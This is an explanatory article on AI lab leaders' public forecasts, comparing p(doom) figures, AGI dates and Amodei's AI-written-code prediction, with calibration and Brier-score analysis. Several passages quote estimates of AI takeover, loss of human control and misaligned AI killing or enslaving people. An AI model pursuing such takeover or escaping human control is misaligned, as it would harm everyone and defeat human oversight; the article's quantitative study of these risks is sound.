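# What public probability statements from AI lab leaders do to policy and markets

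## What numbers have AI lab leaders given, and what do they mean?

AI lab leaders (the chief executives, founders and research heads of the companies that build the most capable models) often make public forecasts about their technology, many of them numerical. They have given dates for when machines will match human ability, percentages for job losses, and odds of a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. The most quoted leaders are Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes Claude; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind; and Elon Musk, whose companies make the Grok models. Legislators, investors and journalists repeat the figures, often without mentioning the question that the leader was answering.

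At a summit in Washington on 17 September 2025, Jim VandeHei, chief executive of the news outlet Axios, asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", industry slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI*, Amodei said he hated the term but gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". His answer is a typical probability statement, meaning a public claim that attaches a number, a range or a dated likelihood to a future event.

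In the words Axios reports, Amodei did not say what event would count as things going really badly, by what date it would have happened, or what conditions his estimate assumed. The 25% may assume that companies keep racing each other, or that governments step in, or it may average over both. The two figures also add up to 100%, which, taken literally, leaves no probability for a middling result in which AI does a fair amount of good and a fair amount of harm.

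Journalists had to decide for themselves which event the probability referred to, and they chose different ones. Axios explained p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* linked the figure to job losses and security risks. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* applied it to anything large enough to threaten the systems a society runs on, from misuse to runaway AI. A year later, Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, interpreted the future that might go badly as "our existence". A person could reasonably think 25% is far too low for serious job losses and far too high for human extinction.

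### What a checkable forecast contains

A forecast needs four parts if people are to mark it right or wrong later: an event, a deadline, a probability, and a resolution criterion, which is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the event happened. Many forecasts also need a condition, such as "if no government intervenes". Suppose Amodei had instead given a 25% chance that AI systems cause the deaths of at least a tenth of the world's population before the end of 2035, with United Nations population estimates used to decide whether this happened. In 2036 there would be little dispute about the outcome, even among people who had thought the figure absurd.

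A single outcome can't show whether a forecaster was right to say 25%, since that forecast allows for either result. Over many forecasts, one can test calibration, which means checking that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Extinction forecasts are harder to test because no one would be left to score one that came true, and survival barely distinguishes between rival forecasters. Someone who said 10% gave survival a 90% chance and someone who said 1% gave it 99%, so survival is only 1.1 times as likely under the lower forecast.

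Speakers also differ in what they mean by p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes it as a best guess at the probability of an existential catastrophe, which for some means literal extinction and for others includes the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. In July 2026 Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, interviewed Musk. According to *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a transcript on the site CEOInterviews.AI, he thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control in ten years' time, any more than chimpanzees would be in charge of us. He also called an age of "amazing abundance" the most likely outcome, and the risk from AI and robots "not zero". Musk's p(doom) in that interview was above one half if doom includes loss of control, but if it means extinction, he indicated only that it was above zero.

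Forecasts of capability depend on two other loosely defined terms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most or all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Much of the industry had settled on roughly this usage by early 2025, according to Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off*, though definitions still varied between companies. A company that defines AGI as matching people at "most" cognitive work could announce it years before a company that requires "all" would agree.

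### Four kinds of statement

Amodei's 25% is an example of the first of four kinds of statement, the probability of catastrophe, which speakers typically give without a date. Forecasts of when AI will reach a capability tend to include a date but no numerical probability. Hassabis said on the Big Technology podcast in January 2025 that AGI, which he defined as a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can, was "probably a handful of years away". The event is fairly clear, but "probably" might mean 55% or 90%, and "a handful of years" might mean three or seven.

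Lab leaders also make economic forecasts. Musk told The Economist, in a remark that Royle quotes, "Money won't matter in 2036." He reasoned that AI and robots will make goods extremely cheap and governments will pay everyone a high income. No statistic measures whether money matters. Musk's forecasts about robots are much easier to settle because robots can be counted. On 23 September 2026 he told the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV to expect at least a billion humanoid robots within ten years, and perhaps 10 billion in fifteen and 100 billion in twenty. *央视财经专访埃隆·马斯克，完整视频来了！* (陈, 2026), which reproduces the interview in Chinese, includes his reasoning that if the number of robots doubles every year, it grows about tenfold every three or four years. His own figures imply slower growth, tenfold every five years.

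The remaining kind of statement uses "could" or "may" instead of a probability. In May 2025, Amodei said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported. "Could" is compatible with any probability above zero, so the claim cannot turn out false, but the figures and the five-year limit together make it look very much like a forecast. Amodei later told Axios that the outcome was not certain but "likely enough to happen" that Anthropic felt a need to warn people (*Washington's next big debate*, 2025). That describes a threshold for speaking up, which sensible people might set at 5% or at 50%. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of powerful AI, that AI "will disrupt" half of these jobs over one to five years, which is a more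 definite prediction of a much milder effect.

### How the catastrophe figures have changed

Amodei's figures rose from 10–20% in 2023 to 25% in 2025, but the record doesn't really show that he has grown more worried. He gave the earlier figure at a Fortune conference in Utah in July 2023, when the journalist Jeremy Kahn asked whether he was an optimist or a pessimist (Oreskovic, 2023, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*). Amodei guessed that things would go really well, with a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". He had just sorted AI's dangers into short-term ones such as bias and misinformation, medium-term ones such as the misuse of models in biology, and long-term ones in which AI systems become too autonomous to stop. Kahn's opening question had been about existential risk, so "this" probably refers to the long-term dangers, but it could refer to all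 of them.

In mid-2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column put Amodei "on the record" at 10–25% without naming the interview, and treated the range as the chance that AI wipes out humanity. That September, Axios wrote that he had already been on record at 25%, omitting the lower end of the range. Amodei may have held the same view throughout, or he may have become more pessimistic. Each of the three figures came with a different description of the event, so there is no way to tell which.

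Musk has become vaguer about his number. *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that in October 2024 he told an investment summit in Riyadh that AI would most likely be great, but that the chance "that it goes bad" "could be 10% to 20%". In the July 2026 interview, Minton Beddoes brought up the figure, as a 10–20% chance of killer robots wiping out humanity. Musk replied that the risk was not zero and that he had decided to look on the bright side. When she asked whether the 10–20% still held, he talked about the heat death of the universe. He did not repeat the range in either reply. According to the summary printed above the transcript, however, he maintained it. Fong, in *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI*, also attributes to him a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI annihilating humanity, apparently from the same interview.

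TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) reported the range again in September 2026, when Senator Ted Cruz said Musk had given it to him as the chance that humanity would be destroyed. Two weeks later, on Chinese television, Musk put the chance of a prosperous future at 90% and spoke of a 10% risk of 被替代 ("being replaced"). The interviewer had asked how ordinary people would adapt to a world full of robots, so the word could refer to workers or to the species, though Musk went straight on to the need for AI safety. The Chinese news site 观察者网's *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026) reported that on 1 December 2026 he told Tablet magazine there was a non-zero chance that superintelligence would get out of control and destroy all or nearly all of humanity. He described the event more clearly there than in any of his other statements, but did not give a number.

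Press tallies obscure these differences. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) listed Musk's estimate as 10–20%. Four days later, *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) gave it as 10–30%.

Altman has avoided giving numbers. *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman on the dichotomy* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) revived an older remark of his that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", with great companies in the meantime. Taken literally, this is a p(doom) above 50%, but hardly anyone takes it literally. TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a reporter on Capitol Hill asked him for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. He answered that the odds were "very low" and declined to give a number or even a range, saying that anyone who could must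 be better than he is at statistics or at predicting the future. This answer is modest, but "very low" could mean one in fifty or one in a million, and no regulator would treat those odds alike.

Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer (an executive rather than a research head), told Royle that the chance of extinction is "not zero" and that anything more precise would be guessing. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2025 that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high" but that he was optimistic, because the higher the risk gets, the more likely people are to rally against it. His answer involves two probabilities, the risk if nobody reacts and the risk once people have reacted. Most people who give a p(doom) figure don't indicate which they mean. According to Axios's explainer on p(doom), Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs and a long-standing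 sceptic, calls every such estimate a wild guess and considers doom much less likely than nuclear war.

The most carefully specified figures since September 2026 come from Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes two estimates from a lecture Christiano gave in November. He put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. Separately, and without that condition, he gave "maybe 20 percent" for misaligned AI disrupting normal life within a year because people are dead or enslaved or suffer collateral damage. Wilkins begins by saying that a coin toss may be the best odds of averting a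 takeover "over the next year or so", which combines the 50% estimate with the deadline from the 20% estimate and omits the condition.

Put side by side, the statements look like this.

| Speaker | When | Figure | Event | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | July 2023 | 10% or 20% | "this will go wrong" | none | Oreskovic |
| Amodei | by mid-2025 | 10–25% | AI wipes out the species (Axios's wording) | none | Axios |
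| Amodei | Sept 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | Axios |
| Musk | Oct 2024 | 10–20% | "it goes bad" | none | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Musk | July 2026 | "not zero" | risk from AI and robots | none | *Elon Musk on AI* |
| Musk | Sept 2026 | 10% | "being replaced" | none | 陈 |
| Musk | Dec 2026 | not zero | all or nearly all humans die | none | 观察者网 |
| Altman | July 2026 | "very low" | AI wipes out humanity | none | TMZ |
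| Pichai | 2025 | "pretty high" | underlying risk, before people react | none | Axios |
| Ibrahim | Aug 2026 | "not zero" | human extinction | none | Royle |
| Christiano | Nov 2026 | about 50% | AI takeover, if developers go as fast as possible | none | Wilkins |
| Christiano | Nov 2026 | maybe 20% | death, enslavement or collateral damage from misaligned AI | one year | Wilkins |

### The dates that are still open

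AI lab leaders tend to give rough deadlines for AGI and rarely attach probabilities. According to a New York Times report cited by Axios, Altman told Donald Trump shortly before the January 2025 inauguration that the industry would deliver AGI during the new presidential term. Amodei said at Davos that same month that models would gradually become better than people "at almost everything" within two or three years. A year later, he wrote in an essay that he expected AI "more capable than everyone" in one to two years. Both of his statements point to 2027 or the very start of 2028, so his predicted date did not move back over that year. In a passage of the essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he also wrote that if the exponential progress continues, "which is not certain", AI cannot be more than a few years from surpassing people at essentially everything.

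Musk has pushed back his forecast for when AI will match or exceed the intelligence of all humans combined. In Riyadh in 2024, he expected AI to do anything a human can do within a year or two, and to match all humans combined probably three years after that, or in late 2028 or 2029. In July 2026, he put the point at which AI exceeds the sum of human intelligence "roughly five years" away, or about 2031.

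| Speaker | When | Date implied | Capability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Jan 2025 | around 2030 ("a handful of years") | all human cognitive capabilities | Axios |
| Altman | Jan 2025 | by Jan 2029 | AGI, undefined | Axios |
| Amodei | Jan 2025 | 2027 to Jan 2028 | better than people at almost everything | Axios |
| Amodei | Jan 2026 | 2027 to Jan 2028 | more capable than everyone | Axios |
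| Pichai | mid-2025 | after mid-2030 ("a bit longer" than five years) | AGI | Axios |
| Musk | Oct 2024 | late 2028 to late 2029 | what all humans can do combined | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Musk | July 2026 | about 2031 | more than the sum of human intelligence | *Elon Musk on AI* |

Axios complained in early 2025 that "a few years" is a convenient forecast because it is close enough to excite people and distant enough for them to forget the promise. That criticism is fair to Hassabis, who predicted a handful of years, but less fair to Amodei, whose forecast period begins within weeks and who will find it hard to revise the forecast without anyone noticing.

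### Why two people who both say 10% may disagree

The figures above may refer to different events, but even figures for the same event, such as human extinction, can have different deadlines. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks, has given 10–20% within three decades, while Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has given more than 10% within one. To compare such figures, one can convert them into a hazard rate, the yearly chance of an event given that it has not happened yet. If that rate is a constant *h*, the chance over *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. Ten percent over ten years then requires about 1.05% a year, and ten percent over thirty years only 0.35%, a third as much. The constant rate is a simplification, since most people who worry about superintelligence would expect the risk to be concentrated around the time it arrives. Deadlines are also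 easy to misreport. Shendruk's September 2026 critique of Hubinger's figure changes "the next decade" to "by 2030".

Even when two people mean the same event and the same deadline, they can reach 10% in different ways. If we leave aside catastrophes that don't require superintelligence, the probability of doom is the probability that superintelligence arrives by the deadline, multiplied by the probability of doom if it does. Suppose Ann is certain it will arrive and thinks it would have a 10% chance of killing everyone. Ben thinks it has only a 20% chance of arriving, but a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does, so his estimate is also 10%. News that AI progress is speeding up wouldn't change Ann's estimate but could raise Ben's to 50%. News of an alignment breakthrough would lower both estimates, while a slowdown in research could lower only Ben's.

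Two forecasters can also give the same number but differ in how much they expect it to change. One may have weighed detailed scenarios and come out near 10% each time. Another may think it 80% likely that the worry is mistaken and 20% likely that the risk is 50%, which also averages to 10%. The two estimates are equivalent for a single bet, but the difference matters to someone deciding whether to wait for more evidence, because the second forecaster expects to learn something that will move the figure a long way.

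Much of this is lost when people outside the labs hear the number. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, written in September 2026 after Hubinger's estimate had spread far beyond the industry, observes that among researchers a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside the field compare it with the risk of flying. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of planes has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Minton Beddoes put the same comparison to Musk, using one of his rockets as the example.

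The comparison is only partly apt. Engineers estimate aviation risk as a frequency, from a century of flights. No such record exists for extinction by AI, so researchers who give a probability are reporting a degree of belief. The software engineer Jake Gold thinks that most lay listeners miss this. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), he writes that they hear a percentage from someone with "alignment science" in the job title and assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a track record of predicting such an event. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", backed by the speaker's reputation. Hinton made a similar point to CNN, saying that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling".

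Shendruk's best evidence is a forecasting exercise that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022 with 169 experts and forecasters. In nearly every group, estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0% to about 75%. That spread shows that there is no agreed method, but not that every estimate is equally baseless. The highest group median was 4.75%, among general specialists in existential risk. Amodei's 10–25%, if it referred to extinction, would be well above the typical specialist's estimate in 2022, though AI has advanced a great deal since.

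The public is partly right to take these figures seriously, even when they rest on personal judgment. Someone who sincerely believes they have a 10% chance of dying in a particular aircraft has a reason not to board it, whether the 10% comes from crash statistics or from a bad feeling about the engineer. But listeners can't tell how firmly the speaker holds the figure, or whether next month's evidence might halve it.

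## How accurate have their checkable forecasts been?

Lab leaders' forecasts about AI capabilities are easier to check than the odds they give for catastrophe, and a fair number of the deadlines have passed. Most of the well-known forecasts had not come true by the date given. The best documented is Amodei's forecast about computer code. It came close to true at his own company some months late, and it is still false for the software industry as a whole.

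Keenable's online index, *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, lists 44 dated predictions about AI and automation that had failed by 28 August 2026. Thirty people made them, the earliest in 1950. Musk has six entries, more than anyone else, while Amodei, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have two each. The index is useful for finding forecasts, but it can't show how often anyone is right because it includes only misses. Some of the grades are also doubtful. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, stated his forecast as a spread of probabilities, but Keenable graded only the early end, which Legg had called plausible.

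The table lists ten forecasts by lab leaders that have come due, and one by a lab that nearly has.

| Who and when | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome | Room for dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2019 | a million robotaxis | end of 2020 | missed | almost none |
| Musk, 2020 | "vastly smarter" AI within five years | 2025 | missed | some: smarter at what? |
| LeCun, 2022 | a model trained on text will never learn that an object on a table moves with the table | none ("never") | wrong within about a year | little about the answer, more about what it proves |
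| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any human | end of 2025 | missed | some: smarter at what? |
| Musk, Oct 2024 | AI can do anything a human can, in a year or two | Oct 2026 | missed | little |
| Altman, early 2025 | AI agents might join the workforce | end of 2025 | true of some programming work | a great deal |
| Amodei, Mar 2025 | Anthropic's models may reach its third safety level | end of 2025 | Anthropic applied that level in May 2025 | some: Anthropic defines the level |
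| Amodei, Mar 2025 | AI writes 90% of the code | Sept 2025 | missed | some: whose code? |
| Amodei, Mar 2025 | AI may write essentially all of the code | Mar 2026 | not met | a great deal: "may" |
| Altman, Oct 2025 | an intern-level AI researcher at OpenAI | Sept 2026 | OpenAI declared it met | a great deal: OpenAI's own definition |
| Anthropic, Mar 2025 | "powerful AI" | early 2027 | open | a great deal |

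Musk's forecasts about robotaxis, "vastly smarter" AI and AI smarter than any human, and Altman's about agents, come from Keenable's index. Musk's robotaxi forecast is the easiest to check, because robotaxis can be counted, and there were nowhere near a million in 2020. His forecasts about intelligence are harder to judge, since a model can beat every human at one task and lose to most of them at another. He set a clearer standard in Riyadh in October 2024, when he gave AI two years to be able to do "anything a human can do". That deadline passed in October 2026, a month after OpenAI reported that its agents still needed a good deal of human steering on research tasks, which involve no physical work.

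### Which code, and whose?

On 10 March 2025, in answer to a question about jobs, Amodei said he expected AI to be writing 90% of "the code" in three to six months (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He added that programmers would still have to decide what the software should do, how to design it and whether the design was secure. His forecast was therefore about who would write the code, and he expected programmers to become more productive as long as those other tasks remained.

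A photo caption soon dropped the "may" from Amodei's forecast and had him saying that AI will be writing all code by the same time next year. The caption ran in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025), which set the forecast beside remarks from other companies.

The larger difficulty is that Amodei didn't define "the code" when he made the forecast. It could mean all the software in the world, all professional software, or only Anthropic's. It could also include every line a model produces, even scripts that an engineer runs once and deletes, or only merged code, meaning lines added to the shared codebase that a company's products run on.

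When Amodei made his forecast, AI wrote perhaps a quarter to a third of code in the places where anyone had measured it. For *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti and colleagues trained a classifier to tell human-written Python functions from AI-written ones, using human examples from 2018, before capable code generators existed, and similar functions that they had AI produce. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) reports their estimate that AI wrote 29–30% of the functions by US contributors to GitHub, the main site for sharing code, at the end of 2024. It also cites Pichai's figure of more than a quarter of new code at Google that October. Anthropic's own share was lower: its *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the company's merged code in the low single digits before February 2025, when it released a preview of its programming agent, Claude Code. By that measure, Amodei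 was forecasting a rise from a few percent to 90% within half a year.

The forecast had not come true by September. Just after the deadline, the news site The Information asked Claude to grade it, and Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20–25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but no better evidence puts the industry-wide share near 90%.

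It is less clear whether the forecast held at Anthropic itself. In October 2025 Amodei told Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it did on many teams, but "not uniformly". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published that month by the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines across the company, and 90% on a minority of teams. With throwaway scripts included, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. The estimate is an informed guess based partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff, but Anthropic had published no figure of its own.

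By the twelve-month mark, the forecast looked much better. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who heads the Claude Code product but isn't one of Anthropic's leaders, wrote that he hadn't written any code himself for over two months and that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated (Fortune, 2026). A technology blogger who had noted the date a year earlier, expecting a laugh, concluded in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) that Amodei had been wrong mainly in putting the point too glibly.

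Anthropic's count is lower than Cherny's. As of May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast, Claude had written "more than 80%" of merged code. The company explains in a footnote that its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code. It adds that the 80% figure is conservative, because its tracking has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools rather than people. The true share of merged code may well have passed 90% at some point in 2026, but Anthropic hasn't shown that it did.

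Outside Anthropic, the reported shares of AI-written code are lower, and they measure different things. Pichai said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of Google's new code, subject to engineers' approval. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares his figure with a survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, and warns against averaging the two. Sonar's respondents all already used AI at work, and they estimated how much of their own code AI had written or "significantly assisted". JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, held between May and July. Cross (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, gives its result as 47%, but that figure is based on what developers said about their own work, not a count of all new code.

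| Whose code | When | What counts | AI's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US contributors on GitHub | end of 2024 | Python functions | 29–30% | *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* |
| Anthropic | before Feb 2025 | merged code | low single digits | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Oct 2025 | merged lines | about 50% | Redwood Research |
| Google | autumn 2025 | new code | 50% | EconoTimes |
| Sonar's respondents | 2025 | own code, written or assisted by AI | 42% | EconoTimes |
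| Google | Apr 2026 | new code | 75% | EconoTimes |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | merged lines | over 80% | Anthropic |
| JetBrains' respondents | mid-2026 | own code | 47% | Cross |

The table also shows an error in Keenable's entry for this forecast. The entry cites "later" estimates of 25–30% at major companies, but Google had reached that level five months before Amodei spoke.

The forecast failed under every reading that has been decently measured. It was at least eight months late if "the code" meant Anthropic's merged code, and it is still false if it meant the industry's. But someone who believed Amodei in March 2025 would have anticipated the following year better than someone who dismissed him because Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code.

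A high share of AI-written code also means less than it seems to. Models make low-value code very easy to produce, so the AI share can climb while useful output barely increases. Redwood Research guessed that engineers with 90% of their code written by AI would work less than twice as fast. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls that "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. By October 2026 Pichai had abandoned the AI share as a measure. Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, reports that Google now tracks productivity and quality instead.

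### Agents at work and the research intern

Altman's forecast that AI agents might join the workforce in 2025 is hard to judge. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, had not become ordinary colleagues across the economy by December 2025, but "might" and "join" are too vague to clearly promise that. Cherny's experience suggests that by late 2025 some agents were typing most of a programmer's code. They were less established at Altman's own company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that at the start of 2026 the company's median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used them "only in modest amounts". Until June 2026 the agents in its research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than the people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every eight-hour day a person worked.

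OpenAI's automated research intern is the only prominent dated target that a lab has declared met on time. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, Altman announced the target on a livestream in October 2025, calling it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He also said OpenAI might fail completely. The Decoder reported at the time that the intern was supposed to speed up human research significantly.

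On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, "according to our measurements", it had reached the goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The evidence it published falls a little short of that description. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, excluding cases with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But a human had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and a task of a few days is several times longer. High-level planning made up a minimal part of what the agents produced.

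None of this refutes the claim, since human interns need supervision too. But an outsider can learn rather little from the episode about how well Altman forecasts, because OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured the outcome and announced the result. A company can also bring about its own goal by working towards it, whereas Amodei's forecast about everyone's code was mostly outside his control. OpenAI deserves credit for naming a month in advance and for publishing figures that count against it.

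### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

In a March 2025 proposal for the White House's AI Action Plan, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". At the Council on Foreign Relations that month, he said he meant models that are as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields and can do any job a person can do remotely, including tasks that last for months.

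Amodei, however, expected such models in two, three or "maybe four" years, which means between March 2027 and March 2029, and put his confidence at "70 or 80 percent". The company's date was at or before the start of its chief executive's range. Amodei's forecast included an event, an outer deadline and a probability, which makes it one of the few nearly complete forecasts that any lab leader has given. Officials who read the company's submission saw the earlier date with no indication of confidence.

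With a few months to go, parts of the description look within reach. According to Anthropic, the length of tasks that models can complete has been doubling about every four months, and Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least sixteen hours in the spring of 2026. Two more doublings would give 64 hours, or eight working days, by about the end of the year. But the benchmark behind these figures requires success only half the time, which few employers would accept from a remote worker. Anthropic also reported in the same document that Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue still had large gaps.

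Amodei's own date has stayed roughly the same. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that powerful AI is likely if the trends in AI progress continue for "only a year or two longer", which points to 2027 or 2028. He doesn't mention Anthropic's earlier date of early 2027. Redwood Research had worried about this in October 2025, predicting that Anthropic would be slow to admit it if that forecast missed. The forecast may still prove correct. But neither Anthropic nor the White House set a criterion for judging it, so if models turn out to be brilliant at science but unreliable at long office tasks, each side of the argument will be able to claim it was right.

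In the same essay, Amodei repeats a looser forecast, that AI will let single individuals create billion-dollar companies, but he no longer gives a date. As a sign of progress, he cites teams of "only a few people" that have built businesses with hundreds of millions in revenue. Such a business might well be worth a billion dollars, but his forecast was about companies created by one person.

### Forecasts that proved too cautious

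Only two of Keenable's 44 misses were too pessimistic about AI, and neither came from a lab leader. This is partly because a forecast that a capability will arrive by 2035 counts as correct if it arrives in 2027, however badly the forecast misjudged the pace. Only forecasts that something will never happen, or won't happen before a certain date, can be wrong by being too cautious, and people who sell AI seldom make them.

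In 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, so a model trained on text would never learn it, however powerful it became. Within about a year, GPT-4 answered that question correctly. A child who gave the same answer would be marked correct, though LeCun could reply that a correct answer isn't the same as understanding.

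Amodei also hedged his remark about safety levels, though less heavily. Anthropic's third level is for models that could help an unskilled person build chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and he told the Council that "we may actually hit that this year". About ten weeks later, Anthropic applied the level's protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution. It had not established that the model had crossed the line, so the forecast was only a qualified success.

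### Turning words into a score

The Brier score is the usual way to grade probabilities. It is the squared difference between the stated probability, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 90% scores 0.9² = 0.81, a forecast of 50% scores 0.25, and a forecast of 10% scores 0.01. A forecaster's score is the average over all their forecasts, and lower is better. Answering 50% to every question scores exactly 0.25, so a forecaster who scores above 0.25 would have done better by always answering 50%.

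Scoring Amodei's first forecast requires turning "I think we'll be there in three to six months" into a probability. Redwood Research assumed he gave even odds of it happening within four and a half months, the middle of his range, and inferred a chance of about 65% within six months. It didn't happen, so the squared error is 0.65², or 0.42. The Redwood author had expected this and estimated a gain of "a little over 1 bit" on Amodei. One bit means giving twice the probability to the actual outcome. Amodei had implicitly given it 35%, so the author was claiming to have given it a little over 70%.

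The method fails on his second forecast, that AI "may" be writing essentially all of the code in twelve months, because "may" doesn't specify a probability. If it means 30%, his penalty is 0.09, much better than that of a person who knew nothing. If it means 70%, his penalty is 0.49, almost twice as bad as that person's. If the event had happened, the two penalties would have been reversed. Once the result is known, a speaker who said "may" or "could" can therefore choose the flattering reading, and a critic can choose the unflattering one.

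### Why ten forecasts settle little

A perfectly calibrated lab leader who made ten unrelated forecasts at 80% each would get eight right on average, with a standard deviation of √(10 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 1.3, so six or seven hits would not be unusual. An overconfident leader might also say 80% each time but be right only 60% of the time. The chance of exactly seven hits is 20% for the first leader and 21% for the second, so we could learn almost nothing from that score about which leader was calibrated. With forty forecasts each, they would average 32 and 24 hits, with a standard deviation of about three, so we could usually tell them apart.

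No lab leader has forty graded forecasts, and the ones they have are not independent. Amodei's two forecasts about code, Altman's about agents and OpenAI's about a research intern all depended largely on how fast programming agents improved between 2025 and 2026. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are even more correlated, because the same pace of progress will make nearly all of them too early or nearly all of them too late. If every pair among *n* forecasts has a correlation of *r*, they carry as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, so ten correct AGI dates would be little more evidence of a leader's accuracy than two.

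The forecasts in the first table are also a skewed sample, because journalists and indexers remember bold or embarrassing predictions and nobody has kept a full list of what these people said. The share of forecasts in the table that came true would therefore depend as much on which predictions became well known as on how accurate the forecasters were.

A better kind of record exists, though not from a lab. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* covers an annual publication that has made predictions for the year ahead since 2018 and later graded them in public. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses, a success rate of 48% if only full hits count. The publishers grade their own predictions, sometimes generously. They counted as correct a prediction that investors would put over $100 million into "dedicated AI alignment organisations" because Anthropic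 raised $450 million, although Anthropic also sells chatbots. The predictions carry no probabilities, so the 48% hit rate doesn't show whether the publishers were overconfident. If the predictions were long shots, getting half of them right would be an extremely good result.

### How other executives do

There is little evidence about lab leaders in particular, but senior executives in general are poor at judging how confident to be in their forecasts. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), used ten years of surveys in which finance chiefs, mostly of large American companies, forecast the stock market's return. Each gave a low and a high figure meant to have an 80% chance of containing the return, but the return fell between them 36% of the time.

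If errors follow a normal distribution, ranges that contain the outcome 36% of the time need to be about 2.7 times as wide to contain it 80% of the time. If Amodei's range of three to six months was similarly narrow, widening it by that factor around its midpoint would move its upper end to about nine months. After fourteen months, the AI-written share of Anthropic's merged code had still not been shown to reach 90%.

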